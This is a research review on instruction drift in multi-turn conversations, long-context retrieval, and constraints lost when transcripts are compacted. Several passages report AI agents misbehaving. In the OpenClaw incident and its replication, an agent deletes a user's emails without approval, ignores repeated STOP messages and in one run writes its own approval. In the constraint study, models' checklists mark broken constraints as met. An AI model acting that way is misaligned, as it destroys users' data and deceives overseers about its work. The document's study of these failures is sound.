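| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full instructions in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of all pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
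| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss, but an application can't predict which turn will be the last. Repeating the pieces at every turn is more practical and recovered 31% of the loss in GPT-4o-mini and 18% in GPT-4o. The most informative comparison is between the second and last rows. In both, the final message contains the entire task, but the models scored 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation came before it, so something in that conversation must have misled them.

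A model's early answers may contribute to its later failures. In programming and arithmetic, the average score was 30.9% when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when it waited until the last fifth. Answers also got longer from one attempt to the next. Even the correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those from full instructions, probably because they contained leftovers from earlier attempts. But a model might answer early on tasks it would misunderstand anyway, so these comparisons can't show that the early answers caused the failures. To test that, researchers have to change the earlier replies and keep everything else the same.

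### Planted mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had already run the kind of test that Gamage proposed, but for simple arithmetic. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total.

Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the study got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the chance of t correct steps in a row is pᵗ. With p = 0.99, that chance falls below half after 69 steps. The models' chances fell below half sooner, partly because their accuracy at each step declined as the conversation went on.

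To find out why, the researchers created histories with a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the history contained more mistakes. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total came before, so the drop was not just an earlier wrong total being carried forward.

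Larger models were no less susceptible to planted mistakes, but models that reason before answering were unaffected. By contrast, Laban and colleagues found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did as badly on split tasks as the others. Sinha and colleagues supplied all the numbers from the start, so a model that reasoned first could work out the next step correctly and ignore the bad example. In a split task, reasoning can't supply facts that the user hasn't mentioned yet. The two reasoning models also wrote replies that were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

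### Removing the replies from real conversations

If earlier replies can mislead a model, an application might do better to leave them out. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on real conversations from two public datasets. They had four models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer users' later messages with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one the same model gave after seeing the full history.

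| What the model received with the current message | Answers compared with those from the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Last exchange only | Often as good |
| User's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly lower quality, but equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The summaries and the last exchange each took up about an eighth as much text as the full history. They were enough partly because 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own, and many others referred only to the previous exchange. With summaries, the models also repeated themselves less, and their typical answer was about a quarter shorter.

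The earlier replies in these conversations came from whichever chatbot the person had originally used, so the main comparison does not strictly test the effect of a model's own words. Huang and colleagues also tested histories containing each model's own replies, and the models did about as well without those replies as with the full history.

Average quality is a poor measure of how well a model follows instructions that apply to a whole conversation, because most messages don't depend on one. At turn 5, the bakery's assistant would no longer see the request for "ounces from now on" if it received only the last exchange. It might still use ounces because the reply at turn 4 did, but after a single reply without measurements, it would have no example to follow. Leaving out only the assistant's replies is safer for such instructions because it keeps everything the customer asked for.

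### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from earlier replies to later ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later asks the model to switch to another method, t-SNE. The model switches but keeps a setting from its UMAP code, which causes a bug. Without its previous reply in the transcript, the model writes correct code.

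To estimate how common this is, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations. It found pollution in 14.3% of the replies and 39% of the conversations. In the most common kind, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or structure of an earlier reply instead of following the user's new instruction, even though only the instruction was binding.

The researchers then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 cases of the three main kinds disappeared. This suggests that the length of the history had not caused them, but the result is unsurprising because a model can't carry over a bug that is no longer in the transcript. The test also didn't measure whether the new answers were better overall. In one new answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", so it had mistaken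 the filler for its own work.

### Replacing replies with "Acknowledged"

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the earlier replies contribute to failures on split tasks. They first repeated the comparison between full and split tasks with five models, including some newer ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the tasks lowered scores by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The newest models' scores fell least, but the drops were still considerable.

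The researchers then took the finished conversations, kept the user's messages and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model wrote its final answer again with this history. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain equal to only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the tasks.

The average is small because much larger effects in both directions partly cancel out. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores for tool calls rose by 0.223, while programming scores fell by 0.133, perhaps because the last step of a programming task often builds on an earlier draft. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its replies. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a model can give a different answer on a second run even if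 nothing has changed.

Replacing the replies also made the history much shorter. To check whether the length mattered, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as each original reply. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two versions, the short one raised scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The benefit seems to come from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the history.

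In a second experiment, they replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all the later ones, with the user's messages unchanged. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of 237 conversations. This figure can't be compared directly with the gain of 0.027 because the two describe different groups of conversations.

The researchers had picked these 237 because the model did well on the full task and clearly worse on the split one. On right-or-wrong tasks, that means every conversation had ended in failure, so a change could only help or do nothing. Conversations that had gone well, and that a change might have spoiled, were not in the sample. Each conversation also had about six replies to replace, and a single improvement was enough for it to count. If a rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck alone, at least one of six would succeed in

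1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

of conversations. The actual figure for right-or-wrong tasks was 48.4%.

Luck does not explain everything, however. For 40 of Qwen3-14B's failed or degraded conversations, Li and colleagues compared each edited rerun with a rerun from the same point without any edit. The edited reruns scored 0.085 higher on average. The edit helped in 57 of 219 comparisons, did harm in 35 and made no difference in the rest. A single reply can therefore derail a conversation, although most replies don't. A reply's distance from the final question hardly mattered, so an application couldn't find the harmful replies by position alone.

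### The dispute over causes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, argue that models hold on to their earlier reasoning even after the user has corrected it. To test this, they had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about as strong when the final answer was wrong as when it was right. They conclude that models build on their previous replies regardless of whether those replies are sound. GPT-4o also traced 70 to 90% of the wrong final answers to problems in earlier replies.

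These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgments about conversations that had already failed. A wrong answer may resemble an earlier one because the model copied it or because the model misunderstood the user in the same way twice. If copying caused most of the failures, replacing all the earlier replies would probably recover more than a seventh of the loss, even though this also removes useful replies.

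Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put the blame on a misunderstanding between the user and the model. The simulated user adds one fact after another but seldom objects to a wrong answer, and the model may take this as approval. A premature answer is also a reasonable thing for a model to give if its training rewarded helpfulness and penalised evasive replies. If C is the conversation, R a reply and I what the user might want, the probability of the reply is

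P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all possible intentions I.

The first factor is how well the model carries out a given intention, and the second is how well it infers that intention from the conversation. A model can be very good at carrying out intentions and still fail because it infers them poorly.

One remedy is to have another model, the mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request, using rules drawn from earlier failures. The assistant then receives only this request. GPT-5.2 solved more than 90% of the full tasks but only 48.5% of the split ones. The mediator raised the split-task score to 72.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised the score from 53.6% to 73.9%. A memory system that looked up facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, so the models evidently had the facts but used them badly.

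Liu and colleagues argue that no amount of training can solve the problem, because the user leaves out information the model needs. The user does leave out information in the early turns, but has supplied all of it by the end of a split task, and the same models usually succeed when they get the pieces as a list. The mediator's success doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the mediator clarifies what the user wants but also removes the assistant's earlier replies. One of the rules it learned is to ignore those replies.

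Both explanations are probably right in part, and the two problems can reinforce each other. A vague request leads the model to guess, and the guess becomes part of the transcript. The model may then keep the guess both because it set that precedent itself and because the user hasn't objected. For example, the bakery's customer might ask for "the rye recipe", get one for a single loaf, and later mention feeding 30 people. The assistant should then work out new quantities, but if it treats its first recipe as settled, it might only suggest slicing the bread more thinly.

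### Training models to recover

The same model can solve a task when it gets all the information at once, so it can be used to train itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for a final answer to which the original model would have assigned a high probability if it had received the whole task in one message. Their training also includes conversations in which the user first gives wrong facts and then corrects them.

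In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) train models in two stages. In the first, a model learns from example conversations to hold back its answer, or ask for a specific missing fact, until it has enough information. This prevents many bad precedents, but it also makes the model hold back too often.

In the second stage, two copies of the model work on the same task. The student goes through the conversation piece by piece and writes its own replies along the way. The teacher, a copy without the extra training, receives all the pieces in one message and writes the final answer. At each token of that answer, the researchers compare the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q and adjust the student to reduce

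½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

KL divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift, is zero when p and q are the same. The student thus learns to answer at the end of a conversation as it would have answered without the earlier turns.

The table shows the share of split arithmetic problems that five models solved before and after this training, next to each original model's score when all the pieces were in one message.

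| Model | One message, original model | Split, before training | Split, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

After training, the models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised the score from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0% with ready-made replies and to 71.7% with the student's own. The model apparently has to be trained to recover from the replies it would actually write. After a brief further round of training on the answer format, the models also made up most of their losses on database queries and tool calls.

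These results show that small models can largely unlearn the problem, at least on tasks of this kind. Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested the models on about 100 arithmetic problems, with a simulated user who always supplies the missing facts eventually. They also tested one model with a user who gave false numbers and later corrected them, and it did about as well. But a model that has learned to wait for more information may annoy people in ordinary conversation, because someone who asks the bakery for a rye recipe usually wants the recipe, not a question about how many people are coming.

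### Whether earlier reasoning stays in the transcript

The defaults for keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the transcript have changed. OpenAI and Anthropic document them as follows.

| Company | Models that keep earlier reasoning by default | Models that drop it by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | Models released before GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | Older Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku up to 4.5 |

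Older models from both companies started their reasoning afresh with every new question, but many current ones do not. Developers can change the default on many models. OpenAI's `reasoning.context` setting lets them choose between `current_turn` and `all_turns`, and GPT-6.1 Sol supports both. Each response shows which of the two applied, which is more reliable than inferring it from the model's name or an old guide.

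Claude models that drop earlier reasoning do so only once the customer sends a new message, because they may need it while a task is in progress. If Claude reasons about a question and then requests a stock lookup, the bakery's software has to send that reasoning back with the result.

Anthropic bills reasoning as output when the model writes it, and again as input on each later turn that includes it. OpenAI allows models to reuse reasoning only within the same family, so if the bakery switched from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 mid-conversation, the new model would get the visible messages without the reasoning behind them.

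Suppose that at turn 3 the bakery's assistant concludes in its reasoning that "ounces from now on" applies to every ingredient, but mentions only flour in its reply. If the reasoning stays in the transcript, the assistant can rely on that conclusion at turn 4. Otherwise it has to interpret the customer's words again. Kept reasoning can also preserve a mistaken conclusion, and with OpenAI's models neither the bakery nor the customer could read the reasoning to find the mistake. The resistance that Sinha and colleagues found in reasoning models was to wrong totals planted in earlier answers, and it may not extend to faulty reasoning that the model receives again on every turn.

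## How well does a model use a very long context?

The leading models now accept about a million tokens, which few conversations reach. But the size of the context window is a poor guide to how well a model uses the text in it. A model might find any single fact in a million tokens and still fail when a question depends on fifty facts scattered over 100,000. A model has different limits on how much text it can accept, search, and reason over together, and product descriptions usually give only the first. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, a decline engineers call context rot.

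Following a rule in a transcript depends on all three. The bakery's assistant will follow "never quote prices" at turn 50 only if the rule reaches the model and the model finds it and applies it to a reply that may be mostly about something else.

### How much text a model accepts

Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply. GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a directory entry based on OpenAI's documentation. Input, reasoning and output share a single window of about a million tokens in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as 杨 reported in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

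At 1,000 tokens per turn, the bakery's wholesale customer could send GPT-6.2 Astra about 920 messages before the input became too long. The bakery would start paying double for input much earlier, at turn 271, because OpenAI doubles the price of all the input in a request with more than 272,000 input tokens.

A chat application may send the model less text than the model can accept. Simons (2026), in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*, reported complaints about the Gemini app, which Google advertises to paying subscribers as having a million-token context window. One user put the real limit within a conversation at about 16,000 tokens, or 25 to 30 messages. Google had not responded when the article appeared, and users can't see what the app sends to the model, so the figure is unconfirmed. Some users said that AI Studio, another Google product, gave them the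 full window.

### Finding a single fact

Researchers usually test a model's ability to search a text by hiding a fact in it and asking for that fact. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the relevant passage to different places in the input. Accuracy was highest when the passage was near the beginning or the end. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) notes that this U-shaped curve appeared in six model families. RULER, a set of tests published by Hsieh and colleagues in 2024, adds harder tasks, such as following a chain of references. In 2025, the database company Chroma tested 18 models on texts of 10,000 to 500,000 tokens and found none that could retrieve facts reliably across its whole context window.

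These results describe older models. Frontier models have now largely solved RULER, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026).

OpenAI's MRCR test is closer to a real conversation. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the test hides several similar passages in a long exchange and asks the model to reproduce one of them, such as the second poem about tapirs. The model has to notice small differences between the passages and keep track of their order, much as it must when a user asks for grams and later for ounces.

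Scores on the version with eight similar passages rose quickly during 2026, and the best models can now use nearly all the text they accept for this kind of search. In March, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) recorded 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro on texts at or near a million tokens. According to Willison, GPT-6 Astra later scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million.

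Some recent models become less accurate at answering questions about a very long text. Eliav generated an encyclopaedia of 8,780 invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Five models answered questions about it, such as what a particular system's star is called. Up to about 64,000 tokens, all five got at least 98% right. In the longest version, nominally 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still got 93 to 100% right, but Claude Sonnet 5 got only 67 to 87%, depending on the format of the text. Each score is based on 20 questions, asked three times, so a single question can change a score by five points.

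Some formats need more tokens, but that explains only part of the difference in results between formats. Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, the shortest version at 374,000 tokens, and second best with tables, the longest at 512,000. With headings and bullet points, three quarters of its wrong answers were refusals, in which it replied that it had too little information although the fact was in the text.

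The dip in accuracy in the middle of a text persists in some current models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that only chooses among given options. In texts of just 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle. The study didn't include the strongest closed models, which may no longer show the effect.

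### Reasoning over many facts

Models have more trouble with questions that depend on many parts of a text. The OOLONG-synth test joins many small classification problems into one long document and includes questions about the document as a whole. As of October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* still listed it among the tests that frontier models had not mastered.

A task that uses a long text can become harder even if the text gets no longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and made the tasks harder in several ways. It tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier versions, but all of them did much worse as the difficulty increased.

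*GraphNIAH* (2026) varied the length instead, testing reasoning about graphs (networks of linked items) in inputs of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44% at all three lengths, so it failed most of the questions even at the shortest. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

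*LongSocialBench* (2026) comes closer to identifying what goes wrong. On questions about long online discussions, 18 models scored an average of about 28 percentage points below a human reference. Accuracy fell by only 0.07 points for every additional 1,000 tokens. At that rate, a 28-point drop would take 400,000 additional tokens. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 parts of the solution to see which ones helped.

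| Help given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 63.1% |
| Which comments the question is about | 66.7% |
| The right label for each comment | 81.4% |
| Both | 98.6% |

Telling the model which comments mattered helped very little. Classifying each comment for it helped much more, and with both kinds of help it made almost no mistakes, so it could combine the information once it had it. The researchers also examined 50 errors the model made when it had been told which comments mattered. In 60% of them, the immediate problem was how it applied the question's criterion.

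### Why long texts are harder

Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may be true. The causal mask gives the opening of a text an advantage, because every later token can draw on it and pass its content on. The most recent text is close to the reply and often the most relevant to it, while text in the middle has neither advantage.

But position alone can't explain why models follow early instructions less reliably as a conversation grows. If the customer asks for ounces at turn 3, that request starts at the end of the text, is about halfway through at turn 6, and is a tenth of the way in at turn 30. If only position mattered, compliance should dip early and then recover. In Gamage's trials, the rules came at turn 2, yet Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points was still falling at turn 25.

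Another likely cause is that a longer text has more irrelevant passages that could match a token's query well. Suppose the match scores of irrelevant passages are independent and follow a normal distribution. The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. A relevant passage that scores 4 standard deviations above the average would stand out clearly among 100 irrelevant passages but only barely among 10,000.

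*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compared four kinds of filler text of about the same length, to separate the effect of similarity from that of length. One kind contained names almost identical to the one in the question. Accuracy tended to be lower where the names were more alike, clearly in GPT-4.1 and Gemma and only slightly in a Claude model, but four kinds of filler are too few to establish a trend. In *GraphNIAH*, the type of filler had no obvious effect, but filler such as essays, code and Wikipedia articles probably looks little like the graphs. The bakery's customer would run into the problem of similar text after asking about a dozen loaves, when the flour for the rye is one of many similar quantities in the transcript.

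Models also have few long texts to learn from. A million tokens is roughly the length of *War and Peace*, and even in a novel that long, the next word rarely depends on a detail from the first chapter. Developers can create training examples where it does, but they seldom publish how many they use, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation.

Length by itself might also make a model perform worse. Testing this would require adding text without moving the relevant passage or making it harder to recognise. Eliav's experiment partly does this. Each longer version of the encyclopaedia begins with the shorter one, and at every length Eliav asked the same questions about roughly the first 2,000 tokens.

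Gemini 3.5 Flash could still recall these early facts almost perfectly at 512,000 tokens. But as the context grew, models more often refused to answer questions that contained a false number, such as the wrong width for a star. On the main questions, Sonnet 5's refusals rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 0 to 90% at 128,000. Eliav found that refusals also rose in the fixed set, where the relevant entry stayed in the same place, so the added text changed the models' behaviour even without moving that entry. But the added text consisted of more entries of the same kind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of similar passages. The arithmetic test by Sinha and colleagues has the same limitation, even with an error-free history.

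### Quoting a rule and applying it

A model may fail to follow a rule even when it can find and quote it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) measured both recall of the rules and adherence to them in the same conversations. Seven models wrote research proposals based on 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources. Over six turns, a scripted user asked the model to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component.

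After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a copy of the conversation, so its answer could not act as a reminder. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and most of the shortfall came from a length limit that cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Another model then judged the final proposals. The table shows how often a model restated the constraints correctly but stretched or broke at least one of them in its proposal.

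| Model | Judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 96% |

The size of the problem depends heavily on who judges it and how. Opus considered most of these cases mild, with a constraint stretched but not clearly broken. When it checked Sonnet 4.6's proposals one constraint at a time, it found problems with only 6.2% of the constraints. No brief has more than eight constraints, so by that count at most half of the proposals had a problem, compared with 75% in the table. Human raters saw clear violations in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in a single reply and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported, but the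 exact rates are not.

Length can't explain these failures, because even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window. Some may result from how the model resolves conflicting instructions. For example, a request for another component can conflict with an earlier limit on a project's scope, and the later request would then take precedence under OpenAI's rules. This wouldn't explain exceeding a budget after a request for more novelty, because that request doesn't cancel the budget.

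The prompts also told the models to check their final proposals against the constraints. In 229 cases, the checklist of one of the five commercial models included a constraint that the judge had rated as stretched or broken. The model marked the constraint as met in 223 of these cases and never reported a failure. If the bakery's assistant ended each reply by confirming that it had followed the rules, the bakery could not rely on that confirmation either.

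In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models received formatting rules together with additional tasks. Compliance with the rules dropped to 67–87%, depending on the model and task. Adding a closing sentence that told the model to remember the formatting instructions above raised compliance to 90–100%. This reminder didn't repeat the rules, so the models could evidently have found them without it.

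*We Are What We Remember* (2026) found a similar gap in dialogues where a model plays a character and a memory system supplies facts about that character. The researchers examined 100 failed replies, focusing their selection on failures to use what the character should know. In 64 of them, the model received the necessary information but didn't use it, while in the other 36 the information never reached the model.

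Applying rules also gets harder as their number grows, even in a short prompt. In another experiment, Eliav had models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, such as words to include or avoid. Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. If it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10 rules, and independently of the others, 0.94⁴ ≈ 78% of its essays would have been perfect with 40 rules and about 61% with 80. The additional rules were mostly easier than the first few, so their difficulty doesn't explain the drop. Yet the same model could find a single fact in an encyclopaedia of more than a thousand entries almost without error.

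## What happens to instructions when old turns are cut or summarised?

When a transcript reaches the limit of the context window, or a lower limit set by the application, the conversation can continue only if part of the text is removed. That part may include instructions that are still binding. Unlike in drift, the model then no longer receives those instructions, so it can't attend to them, and telling it to remember the instructions above doesn't help.

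### Four ways to handle the limit

The simplest option is to reject the request with an error. This loses nothing, but the conversation stops, sometimes earlier than the developer expects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, sent long texts to GPT-5.4-mini, which has a documented limit of 400,000 tokens. All inputs of about 300,000 tokens failed, as did some of about 250,000. They suspect a hidden system prompt takes up the missing space, but space reserved for the reply would explain more of the gap. If OpenAI reserves 128,000 tokens, as it does for GPT-6.2 Astra, only 272,000 remain for input.

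Dropping the oldest turns takes no extra model computation, but it removes the earliest instructions first. If the bakery's website kept only the last five turns, the customer's turn 3 request for "ounces from now on" would be gone by turn 8. The bakery's own rules would remain as long as the website sent the system prompt separately each time.

A third option is to clear old tool results, which often take up most of the space when a model reads files or web pages. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that does this, by default once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens. It replaces all but the three most recent tool results with a placeholder and leaves the user's messages alone. But it can remove instructions that reached the model through a tool. In Gamage's trials, for example, the model read its eight rules from a file, and clearing that result would have removed all of them.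 Developers can prevent this by exempting particular tools. Clearing also invalidates the cache from the cleared result onward.

The fourth option is compaction, in which a model summarises the older turns and the summary replaces them. Most programming assistants now use it because it can preserve the gist of a long conversation in very little space.

### One compaction, step by step

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes a version that runs automatically once the input exceeds 150,000 tokens. For the bakery's wholesale customer, whose input at turn t is 1,200 + 1,000t tokens, that happens at turn 149. The server has Claude summarise the conversation and puts the summary in a special block. Claude then answers the customer's question using the summary. The website adds the reply and the block to its list of messages as usual.

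At turn 150, the server ignores every message before the compaction block. If the summary is 1,000 tokens long, the model receives 4,000 tokens: the 2,000-token system prompt, the summary, its 800-token last reply and a new 200-token question. Without compaction, it would receive 151,200 tokens.

The default prompt instructs Claude to write down anything that would help it continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention constraints, though developers can replace it with their own prompt. A summary could correctly list the loaves the customer has asked about and the order they are planning, but leave out their request for ounces. The customer hasn't withdrawn that request, so it is still binding, but it is no longer in the text the model reads.

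Even an instruction that survives may end up in a message with a different role. In Anthropic's example of compaction by the client, a conversation of more than 50 exchanges about a set of files becomes a single assistant message of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The summary includes a note that the user prefers reports in a certain format. Under OpenAI's rules, assistant messages have no authority, so a model would have to treat such a note as evidence of what the user asked for. It can't check the note for errors against the user's own words.

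### A lost instruction in a real inbox

In February 2026, Willison reproduced a first-hand account by Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent (a model that carries out tasks by using tools repeatedly). She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. But her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

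OpenClaw began deleting emails. Over the next few minutes, Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it kept deleting them until she ran to the computer. The OECD incident record *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

Compaction can explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued after Yue sent new messages. The software may have held those messages back until the agent finished its current series of commands, but this isn't clear from her account.

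### How often summaries lose a user's constraints

Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with an inbox of 460 emails, totalling about 157,000 tokens. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. They compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

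In one session, the summary left out the constraint and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten emails. The researchers ran the task up to compaction 20 times and continued each run five times, each time with a differently worded message, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions afterwards.

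The constraint survived summarisation in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). These percentages are rough because the sessions share only 20 summaries. When the first message after compaction repeated the constraint, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In one of those 13, it wrote its own approval and then acted on it.

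For a larger test, the researchers used what they call side constraints, which are standing instructions about how to do a task, such as "use metric, not imperial". They placed each of 15 constraints in the first user message of 50 long records of tool use, 50 long records of online research and 50 long chats. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the constraint was still present after compaction. It agreed with a human on all 50 cases they both checked. The table shows some of the results.

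| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average over all methods and texts was 17%, but the results varied widely. The two methods that don't use a written summary kept almost nothing. Summaries by open models kept 9% on average, while those by GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50% but were more than twice as long.

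The chat texts are also somewhat artificial. Each joins about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might reasonably treat an instruction in the first one as expired. But the research texts for the open models were single tasks, and those models still lost at least 80% of the constraints. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method kept more than 29% of them.

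Constraints that appeared later in the conversation survived compaction more often. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of constraints in the tool-use texts survived when they were in the first user message, 57% when they were in the middle and 80% when they were in the last message before compaction. Halving the length of the text raised the 36% to 59%. Late constraints are closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. A summary is a reply to a long text, and the summariser can overlook an early instruction just as an assistant can. An assistant that overlooks an instruction in one reply may still follow it in the next, but an instruction missing from the summary is lost permanently.

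Models in these tests failed to follow constraints partly because of compaction, but the long text had already weakened the constraints considerably before any compaction took place. Given a choice between two responses to a tool-use question, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant one 46% of the time with no constraint, 65% of the time with the constraint at the top of the full text, and at least 95% of the time with the constraint right after a summary.

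### The same request before and after

Chen used much shorter histories, which leaves less room for drift. Chen tested seven models three times on each of nine rules, such as a spending limit of $100. In each test, the model received one rule, and after some unrelated work the user asked for something that would break it. A program then checked whether the model did what the user asked.

The models never broke a rule when they had the full history. After compaction, they broke rules in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek broke rules in 16 of 27 cases after compaction and in 10 of 27 when it had never received one. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

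Chen also edited summaries by hand to test the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary lacked it and in none when Chen put it back. The model also followed the rule in an uncompacted text of 5,900 tokens, so the missing rule, not the length of the conversation, must have caused these failures.

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. In tests of the five company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large. A business that switches to a cheaper summariser could make its assistant break rules more often, even if the assistant's own model stays the same.

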